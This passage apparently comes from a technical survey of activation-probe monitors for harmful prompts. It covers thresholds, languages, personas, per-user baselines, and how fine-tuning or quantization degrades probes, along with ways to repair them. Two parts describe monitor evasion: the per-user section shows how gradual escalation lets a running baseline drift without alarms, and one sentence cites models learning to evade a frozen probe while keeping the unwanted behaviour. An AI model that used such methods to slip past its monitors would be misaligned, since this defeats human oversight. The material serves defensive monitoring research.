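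The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of one odd token, but a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design also relied on the highest and lowest values across tokens. Because the search used some long prompts to compare designs, this result is weaker evidence that a probe developed only on short prompts will work on long ones. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between AlphaEvolve's probe and the rolling attention probe.

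Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. At the width of Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would fill about 7.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The Gemini researchers could not fit all the long-prompt activations in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out during training.

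#### Formats, thresholds and a second classifier

The rolling attention probe's error rates varied with subject and style as well as length. At its single threshold, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of short harmless security questions, and 11.48% of harmless security conversations with several turns. It missed 8.58% of short attacks, 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Reporting only an overall false-positive rate and recall would hide these differences.

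The choice of threshold also changed the results. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the rolling attention design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks and 9.96% of long ones. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the classifiers were missing too many attacks.

One system combined the probe with a language-model classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It treated low probe scores as benign and high scores as harmful, and sent the cases in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than sending all of them. In one comparison, a combined system beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for most of these settings overlapped.

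A second classifier can correct some of the probe's errors on unfamiliar traffic, but only if the probe sends it the prompts it got wrong. An attack that the mean linear probe scores as clearly harmless would never reach the second classifier, Flash. Long prompts also cost the most to send, since a 900,000-token prompt has 3,600 times as many tokens as a 250-token one.

### Why high-stakes probes generalized better

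McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had better results applying probes to new kinds of text in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect situations, such as medical emergencies, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, using one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and social media posts.

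The attention probe had an average AUROC of about 0.916 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. Simple averaging did almost as well as attention. The researchers also trained probes on prompts with one language, length, tone or style and tested them on prompts with another. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

Prompt length probably explains much of the contrast with Gemini. Average input length in the six datasets ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, and no input was longer than 4,000. The evidence may also be more spread out in these datasets, because an entire medical conversation can indicate high stakes, while a harmful request may occupy a single sentence in a million tokens of code. McKenzie and colleagues saw a small version of the Gemini problem when a harmless request for a Barcelona itinerary, placed before a request for instructions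 on harassing people, lowered the probe's score.

The tests also measured different things. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, whereas the Gemini study set its thresholds on one mix of traffic and applied them to another. McKenzie and colleagues also removed cases that GPT-4o, their labelling model, rated ambiguous, which probably made the test easier. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor 55%.

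A probe that generalizes well by AUROC may still need a separate threshold for each dataset. McKenzie and colleagues compared probe scores with the actual share of high-stakes cases and found that the same score could correspond to different shares in different datasets. The scores matched the actual share especially poorly for mental-health posts and doctor–patient conversations, although the doctor–patient test set was small.

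Labelled examples from the new setting can improve the probe itself. Further training on just 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, raised the average AUROC on the datasets where the researchers tried it. That is far too few examples to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so the operator would still need a larger benign sample.

### Languages and mixtures of languages

McKenzie and colleagues' language test covered English, French, German and Hindi. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tests probes that detect false answers in French, Bangla and Amharic. It used a language model to translate English questions and answers, kept the original labels, and had people check a sample. Because the content stays the same, a change in the scores is more likely to come from the language. But translated English questions may differ from what native speakers ask, so this design could underestimate the difference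 between groups of real users.

Prompts that mix languages may be harder to allow for. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) cites earlier work that found strong transfer from English to French, Bangla and Amharic, but claims to be the first test of false-answer probes on mixed-language input. It uses Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes for harmful prompts on mixed-language inputs, using four open models and ten languages. It compared probes trained only on English with probes retrained on several languages. Retraining improved results for 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and worsened them for 21. The retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.355 and 0.557. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, retraining changed the overall AUROC only from 0.489 to 0.494.

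Each language had only 100 prompts, so some of the individual changes may be due to chance. Another model, Llama Guard 3 8B, assigned the labels, and any errors it made on mixed-language prompts would also affect the AUROC. Even so, the results are so close to 0.5 that a separate threshold for each language would achieve little.

Operators should therefore measure recall as well as false-positive rates in each language. Equal false-positive rates can make a monitor seem fair even if it detects almost nothing it should in one language. Dialects need their own tests, since none of these experiments compared dialects of one language.

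### System prompts, personas and long conversations

Many businesses give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation. It may tell the model to act as a tutor, a game character or a customer-service agent. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how such roles affect activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They used system prompts to give each model 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and averaged the activations of its responses in each role. They then defined the Assistant Axis as

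a = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other roles

The position of an activation h on this axis is h·a, and a high value means that h resembles the model's usual assistant behaviour. The directions that distinguished roles accounted for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. A new system prompt could therefore shift a large part of what a baseline measures, so a separate baseline for each business application is a sensible precaution. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true direction for the assistant persona.

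#### How the topic moves the model along the axis

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users with written backgrounds. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four topics: coding, writing, therapy and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing but moved much further from it in therapy and philosophy.

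The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. A baseline that adjusts only for the number of turns would therefore miss most of the pattern. Adjusting for the content of the latest message could reduce the standard deviation of normal positions to 48–69% of its original size.

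This adjustment could also hide a real risk. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next, positions further from the usual assistant were associated with more harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). If the baseline treats large movements as normal for therapy, the monitor may not raise an alarm when the model responds badly to a distressed user. The operator can avoid this by recording both the adjusted score and the original position. Neither measures harm directly, since the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

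Lu and colleagues also estimated a typical range of positions, using 912,000 responses from the default assistant and the other roles. They set a lower limit at the 25th percentile and pushed back any activations that fell below it. This limit would be a poor alarm threshold for an operator, because a quarter of the responses used to set it were already below it.

#### Longer conversations

Fifteen turns of coding may be too few to show how a coding assistant changes. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial changes in persona in some of them. Shortening the conversation history did not reliably reverse the change, but adding an exchange of about 78 tokens largely did. The study measured behaviour instead of activations, so it can't give a normal range for a monitor, but it suggests that a baseline from short coding chats needs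 checking before anyone uses it on day-long agent sessions. Changes can also begin early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

A conversation can even reverse a probe's ranking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. To measure the probe's accuracy, they used

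margin = Σ_i [score of true answer to question i − score of false answer to question i]

A positive margin means that true answers tend to score higher. The margin went from positive to negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, but changed little for general science questions. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed the same pattern, falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

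The direction seems to depend partly on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. The margin changed much less after the model wrote an openly fictional story. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so tests on small models could miss it. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, many of them unusual, so it is unclear how common these reversals are in real traffic.

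Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. A general test set wouldn't reveal the reversal, since general questions kept their normal ranking. An operator can check for it by adding true and false statements about the current topic to copies of long conversations and seeing which score higher.

### Baselines for individual users

A baseline for each user could account for differences that broad groups miss. A penetration tester and a schoolteacher may use the same coding assistant, but their normal requests are different. A personal baseline might also reveal that someone has taken over an account, if the new user's requests are unusual for its owner but normal for the service.

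There is little direct evidence of how much real users differ. Lu and colleagues simulated their users, and Johnston and colleagues used the names of fictional characters in their tests. The following calculations therefore show only how personal baselines would behave under simple assumptions.

#### Starting with little data

A new user has no history, so the monitor has to begin with the group's baseline. It can then move gradually towards the user's own average, using the same idea as the shrinkage of a covariance matrix:

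estimated mean = (n x̄ + k m) / (n + k)

where n is the number of requests from the user, x̄ is their average score, and m is the group mean. The constant k is the variance of scores within one user's requests divided by the variance of average scores between users. If users differ greatly from one another, k is small and the monitor relies on personal history sooner.

Suppose the group mean is 0, the standard deviation within a user is 1, and the standard deviation between users is 0.5, so k = 4. The table shows how the baseline changes for a user whose requests average 1. The threshold is set to give a 1% false-positive rate and allows for uncertainty about the user's true mean.

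| Requests so far | Estimated mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.97 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 3.26 |

Only the mean is specific to the user. The spread still comes from the group because, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a conformal threshold built from one user's data alone could not raise an alarm until that user had made 99 benign requests.

#### Unequal false alarms

Without a personal adjustment, the same threshold of 2.60 applies to everyone. Over 1,000 harmless requests, a user whose requests score 0 on average then triggers about 5 false alarms, while one whose requests score 1 on average triggers about 55. If alarms lead to blocked answers or account reviews, the second user gets much worse service.

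Raising the threshold for the second user reduces this burden but makes their attacks harder to detect, so the operator should limit how far any personal threshold can rise above the group's. A user who regularly needs a higher threshold, such as a professional security tester, could apply to join a verified group with its own rules.

#### When gradual change becomes normal

Many systems update a running average after every request:

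new mean = old mean + r × (score − old mean)

where r controls how quickly the baseline adapts. If the user's average score rises by d with each request, the baseline eventually follows at a distance of d/r. With d = 0.002 and r = 0.01, that distance is only 0.2.

Suppose a user's average score rises by 5 over 2,500 requests, the standard deviation is 1, and the alarm threshold is always 2.33 above the running mean. The share of requests that raise an alarm grows from 1% to only about 1.7%. A threshold fixed at its original level would by then flag 99.6% of requests. An attacker could exploit this by making each request slightly more harmful than the last. Removing flagged requests from the running mean would not prevent it, because the monitor flags so few.

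A safer system would also compare each request with a group limit that the user can't influence, and compare the user's recent average with a frozen copy of their early baseline. A large difference should lead to a review, since a new job or project could also cause it. An attacker could still open a new account to return to the group baseline, so personal baselines can't replace thresholds for the whole service.

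#### Privacy

To keep a personal mean, the operator needs to store only the number of requests and their average score, not the text, but even this can be sensitive. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, emotional disclosures moved models away from their usual assistant position, so a long-term record of the model's position might indicate that a user was distressed. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities or private emotions could make manipulation and surveillance easier.

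Customers whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping data may not allow it to store even an average tied to one person. A baseline for the customer's whole application would reveal less about each person and accumulate data faster, but it could not be used to detect an unusual change in one user's behaviour.

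## What fine-tuning, quantization and new versions do to a baseline

Separate thresholds and personal baselines account for differences in traffic, but they rely on the model staying the same. Developers often change their models, sometimes only to make them cheaper to run.

### Kinds of update

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Developers choose the rounding to change the model's output as little as possible.

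Fine-tuning has the opposite purpose, since the developer wants the output to change. A cheap and common method called LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The developer can merge the correction into W or keep it separate while the model runs. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantized model.

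New versions often involve much more training. Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one.

### Frozen probes after 12 updates

Duan trained linear probes on two small assistant models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts mixed with similar-looking safe ones. The last probe, which Duan calls a refusal monitor, was trained on XSTest. The high-stakes monitor is the least realistic because its prompts came from artificial templates.

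There were five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. Duan trained LoRA corrections on general instructions, on safety examples and on removing personal data from text, and tested each one both separate and merged. The seventh was a QLoRA correction trained for safety. With six layers and five random subsets of the training data for each probe, this gave 2,520 test cases. (Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen.)

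| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

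AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of all quantization cases. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

Merging made almost no difference, as one would expect if the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the model runs them. The higher rate for QLoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA rows average three sets of training data, while Duan tried QLoRA only with safety data. The difference in data may account for part of the gap.

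The 2,520 cases also provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would, because they come from 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, all using the same two models and four datasets. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to trust for these models, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models or datasets.

#### Some monitors are much more fragile

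| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% FPR | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |

These figures include the quantized models, which showed little degradation. For the fine-tuned models alone, Duan's counts imply that AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at least 82% of personal-data cases and at most 12% of refusal cases.

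The high-stakes probe lost the most recall at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its AUROC barely changed. The personal-data probe lost the most at 5%, where its recall fell by 13.8 points. It lost less at 1%, probably because it had little recall to lose there. All the 1% figures are rough because the test sets had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on their one or two highest scores.

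Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow property, close to the wording of the text, and that the model may encode it in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model specifically on text with personal data. However, safety training left the refusal probe fairly stable, so training a behaviour doesn't always degrade the probe that monitors it.

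AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount, so Duan's results don't show that a quantized model can keep its old threshold.

#### The information moved but mostly survived

In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that median, a probe that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to about 0.848.

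Fine-tuning therefore seems to move the information more than erase it, which explains why Duan could often repair an old probe without new labels. But half of the 42 cases recovered less than the median, and an operator can't know in advance whether a particular monitor will be among them.

The drop in AUROC seems consistent across training runs. When Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by no more than 0.024. In 12 cases, probes on responses lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

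### Probes that survived heavier training

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes lost almost no performance after updates that involved far more training than Duan's. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe prompts on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 800,000 training examples.

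The training and test prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions, such as one about killing a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as one about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on a type of prompt left out of its training data.

Tsatsos also measured how far each update had turned the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. If s is this direction in the old model and s′ is the same direction in the new one, the angle θ between them is given by

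cos θ = (s · s′) / (‖s‖ ‖s′‖)

| Base model | AUROC before | Distilled: rotation, change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation, change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The result held on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, where the change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The probes started with a lower AUROC there, between 0.67 and 0.84.

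The angle of rotation was a poor predictor of which probes would lose accuracy. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

A modest loss is still possible. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model, the 95% interval runs from about −0.045 to +0.039, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. Some results are also much worse than the averages. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for each model, the probe on the distilled Llama model lost 0.019 on average but 0.125 on questions about historical events.

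#### The scores shifted even though the ranking held

Tsatsos's base probes, at their default threshold, flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38 to 68%, although AUROC on this dataset changed by no more than 0.042.

Changing the dataset had an even larger effect than changing the model. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but on the same base models it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. An operator who reuses a probe after an update should therefore expect to reset its threshold, even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

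### What a rotation costs

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the activations vary equally in all directions, a probe that is θ degrees away from the best direction keeps only part of the separation:

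d_old probe = d × cos θ

For a rotation of 32°, cos θ is about 0.85, so a separation of 3 falls to 2.55.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 3 | 2.55 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 75% | 59% |

The share of unsafe prompts that the monitor misses rises from 25% to 41%, even though AUROC falls by only 0.019. Near the top of the AUROC scale, a small drop can correspond to a large increase in missed prompts.

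#### Why the angle alone is a poor guide

The d in this formula is the separation in the new model, which may be larger than in the old one. For example, suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two coordinates, and the old probe uses only the first.

| | Difference between class averages | Rotation | Separation along the old probe | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | (3, 0) | none | 3 | 75% |
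| Update A | (2.55, 1.58) | 32° | 2.55 | 59% |
| Update B | (3, 1.86) | 32° | 3 | 75% |

Both updates turn the direction by the same angle. Update A moves part of the difference out of the first coordinate. Update B keeps the difference in the first coordinate and adds a new one in the second, so the old probe's separation stays the same, although a new probe could use both coordinates and reach a separation of 3.53.

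The models Tsatsos tested seem to have undergone something like update B. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor was more accurate than the original probe had been on the base model. For the distilled Qwen2.5 32B, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.958, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.44. A rotation of 30.5° would reduce the separation to 2.11 and the AUROC to 0.932. This is almost the same as the original probe's 0.931 on the base model, so the extra separation would have offset the rotation.

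The old probe did better than this, with an AUROC of 0.942. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that have little effect on the score, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a trained probe gives some directions almost no weight. The evidence for this pattern comes from four models, and the instruction-tuned models did not show it consistently.

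### Why the two studies differ

The choice of task explains much of the difference between the two studies. XSTest is the only dataset that both used to train probes, and their results on it roughly agree. Duan's refusal probe lost a median of only 0.005 in AUROC there. The large losses in Duan's study came from personal data and a different collection of harmful requests. Tsatsos didn't test personal data, so the favourable result doesn't cover the personal-data probe, which was the most fragile monitor in Duan's study.

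The studies also recorded activations differently. Duan used the final token of a prompt in the chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a plain-text prompt. The final token of a chat prompt comes just before the model's answer, so training that changes how answers begin may disturb activations there more. Averaging can also reduce the disturbance, since the average of eight tokens would vary about a third as much as a single token if the changes at each were independent. Neither study compared the two methods on the same updated model, so these effects are a guess.

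The distilled models had far more training, so the amount of training can't be the explanation, but its content might be. Two of Duan's three LoRA datasets covered narrow subjects closely related to what the probes detect, and training on a narrow subject could move the directions those probes use while leaving others in place. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that four models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of the base models. Training a model directly against a probe does move its representations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models quickly evaded a frozen probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour, although a newly trained probe could still detect it.

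Differences in measurement probably matter less. Duan counted every layer tested, including early ones that an operator might never choose, while Tsatsos used the training prompts to pick the best layer. But when Tsatsos applied a simpler probe at every layer, the worst average loss was only 0.030. Duan's main figure is also a count of large losses, and that count can be high even when the typical loss is moderate. The median loss under LoRA was 0.037, below the cutoff of 0.05.

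The difference between the studies is small in practice for an operator. Duan's results are a strong reason to test every monitor after fine-tuning, and Tsatsos's are a reason not to discard a probe just because the activations have shifted.

### When training changes the answer itself

A probe's score can also change because the model now treats the input differently. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) studied models trained on invented documents, a method researchers use to change what a model believes. The documents described fictitious companies and AI systems and gave the models habits such as self-promotion.

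Before this training, the researchers fitted linear probes on true and false statements, and they kept the probes unchanged afterward. They tested the probes on unrelated facts and on statements about whether people, places and organizations were real. The table gives the AUROC before and after training on the documents, averaged over four versions of each model.

| Test | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
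|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts, as plain text | 1.000 to 0.980 | 1.000 to 0.964 |
| Unrelated facts, in a chat prompt | 0.978 to 0.899 | 0.982 to 0.939 |
| Real or invented | 0.844 to 0.649 | 0.843 to 0.819 |

The probes were trained on plain text, and their performance dropped least when the test used the same format. An operator who revalidates a monitor on plain statements could therefore miss a drop that appears only in chat.

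The fall in AUROC from 0.844 to 0.649 on Qwen may reflect a change in the model rather than an error by the probe. When the researchers asked the model whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, the probability it gave to "real" rose from 1% to 55%. The test labels record what actually exists, so if the model now distinguishes real from fictional less well, the AUROC could fall even though the probe still reads the model's internal state correctly.

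One way to check is to test the model's behaviour alongside the probe, as Nutter and colleagues did. If the behaviour has changed in the same direction as the probe's readings, training a new probe to fit the old labels could hide a real problem.

The effect also depends on how the developer applies the training. When the researchers trained the base version of Qwen on the same documents and then added the resulting weight change to the assistant model, the AUROC for telling real things from invented ones was 0.753 instead of 0.649. Later training doesn't always lower it further. After another round of supervised training, which taught the model to hide its new habits, the AUROC rose to 0.907, higher than before any of the training.

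Some of these results come from much larger models than most of the other evidence. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC on unrelated facts stayed at 1.000, but that result came from a single training run and the easiest of the tests.

Ordinary instruction tuning seems to affect truth probes less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes trained on the base version of Mistral 7B to the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, translations, inventors and animals, these probes were correct 89 to 99% of the time. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned version were at most 0.16 percentage points better, and on translations they were 4.7 points worse.

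### From one training checkpoint to the next

Developers also save checkpoints during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes on early checkpoints and applied them to later ones. The probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitors for harm.

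Their best probe was a small neural network that reads activations from every layer. On OLMo 3 7B, a probe trained on the 200,000-step checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. On Apertus 8B, the AUROC of a probe trained on the 400,000-step checkpoint fell from 0.781 to 0.743.

Comparing an old probe only with its own earlier result can understate how much better a new probe would perform. After 1.4 million steps, the oldest OLMo probe scored 0.741, while a new one scored 0.771. On the last Apertus checkpoint, the gap between the old probe and a new one was 0.043.

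Another design, which added a LoRA correction to the model's own weights and trained it to predict success, did much worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period on OLMo. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the correction's dependence on particular weights, which kept changing. Plain linear probes were too weak to be a useful test, since their AUROC was only 0.581 even on the checkpoint used to train them.

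The researchers also damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. The model's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe predicted a fall from 51.6% to only 45.6%, greatly overestimating how many questions the damaged model would get right. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760, so it could still rank questions by difficulty.

### Unsupervised baselines

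All the measurements above concern trained probes, and none of these studies tested how an update changes the false-positive rate of a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour baseline. The closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. If an operator uses their reconstruction error as an anomaly score, a rise in that error on normal inputs would cause false alarms.

Early results in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) were fairly hopeful. On Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model, judged by how well the model predicted text from the reconstructed activations. They failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusually large amount during fine-tuning.

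Even the successful autoencoders could not reconstruct a few activation vectors with unusually large norms. These were less than 1% of the total and came mostly from line breaks and the marker that begins a text. Researchers can leave them out, but a monitor that scores every token and keeps the highest score could raise an alarm on almost every input, because nearly all inputs contain such tokens.

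Kissane and colleagues remedied the problem by retraining the Mistral autoencoder on only 5 million tokens from the chat model, with results comparable to those of a new autoencoder trained on 800 million.

#### The same features, used differently

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of new traffic from the effect of a new model. They trained autoencoders on six base models, using general text, and measured the share of variation that the reconstruction missed. Switching from general text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. For these models, the change in traffic disturbed the baseline more than instruction tuning did.

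The Qwen models were an exception and changed little from either cause. The researchers think this is because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

Individual activations can change a lot even when reconstruction error rises only modestly. When Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both versions of the model, the activations pointed more than 26° apart for 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The autoencoders still reconstructed these activations fairly well, but with different features. Of the 100 features active for each of these tokens, only about 18 to 67 were the same in both versions.

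Anomaly scores that depend on how rare each feature is, such as the energy score described by Suresh and colleagues, can become wrong when an update changes how often features are active. If a feature becomes active 20% of the time instead of 1%, its weight should fall from about 4.6 to 1.4. With the old baseline, the weight stays at 4.6, so a common feature still counts as a warning sign.

Narrow training may disturb only part of the baseline. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of features at the layer examined. An average over all features could make such a change look negligible.

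#### Why distance baselines may be more sensitive than probes

A simple calculation suggests that an update could affect a distance baseline far more than a probe. Suppose normal activations vary independently along 4,096 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and both monitors start with a 1% false-positive rate. An update then changes the activations slightly along every direction, in ways unrelated to what the probe detects.

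| Change in normal activations | Distance baseline, new FPR | Linear probe, typical new FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average moves by 0.1 in every direction | About 3% | About 1.3% |
| Average moves by 0.2 in every direction | About 30% | About 1.7% |
| Variance rises by 5% in every direction | About 46% | About 1.2% |

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the changes in all 4,096 directions. A shift of 0.2 in each one adds 4,096 × 0.04 ≈ 164 to the average squared distance, which normally varies by only about 90 from one input to the next. The probe combines the same shifts with positive and negative weights, so most of them cancel. (The probe figures assume that the remaining shift raises the scores.)

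The probe's advantage depends on the shift being unrelated to the probe's direction. A shift of 0.1 in each of 4,096 directions has a total length of 6.4. If the whole shift were along the probe's direction, nearly every benign input would raise an alarm.

Keeping fewer directions makes the distance baseline less fragile. With 100 directions instead of 4,096, the shift of 0.2 would raise its false-positive rate to only about 2%. Real updates won't change every direction equally, so an operator still has to measure each update's effect.

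## Repairing, transferring or refitting after an update

To get a working monitor after a model changes, an operator can keep the old monitor, recalibrate it, realign it, transfer one from another model, or refit. Each option takes more resources than the one before it.

An operator who keeps the existing monitor after an update still has to revalidate it. The operator runs a labelled test set through the new model and measures the monitor's AUROC, along with its recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold. If all three are close to their old values, no further work is necessary.

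Recalibrating a monitor requires only benign inputs scored on the new model. Recalibration is enough when the monitor still ranks inputs well but its scores have shifted.

Realignment needs anchor prompts, a fixed set of unlabelled prompts that the operator runs through both versions of the model. The operator then uses the paired activations to fit a map that converts new activations to the old coordinates. Realignment can work if the update moved the information without erasing it. The operator needs either the old model or its stored activations on the anchor prompts.

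Transfer uses the same kind of map, but the probe comes from a different model. It suits an operator who replaces one company's model with another's and has no labelled examples.

Refitting means training a new probe on the new model's activations, which requires labelled examples. It can take less work than its place in this order suggests. If the old training prompts are still available and their labels describe the prompts themselves, the labels remain valid, and the operator only has to run the prompts through the new model before training the probe. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining in that case. They see transfer as a stopgap for when the training texts are private, deleted, or held by another company.

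An unsupervised baseline needs no labels, so the operator can refit it by running the reference sample through the new model and computing a new mean and covariance. The rest of this section is mostly about probes. Any repair can change the scale of the scores, so the operator needs to recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

### Duan's repair test

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of monitor, update and other settings, after finding that fine-tuning often made probes stale. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted a map A from unlabelled prompts that did not appear in the monitor's test. The old probe then read the mapped activation:

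score = w·(A h_new) + b

In 105 cases the old probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111.

| Monitor | Cases tested | Cases needing repair, all repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 54 | 51 |
| Harmful requests | 54 | 27 |
| High stakes | 54 | 24 |
| Refusal | 54 | 9 |

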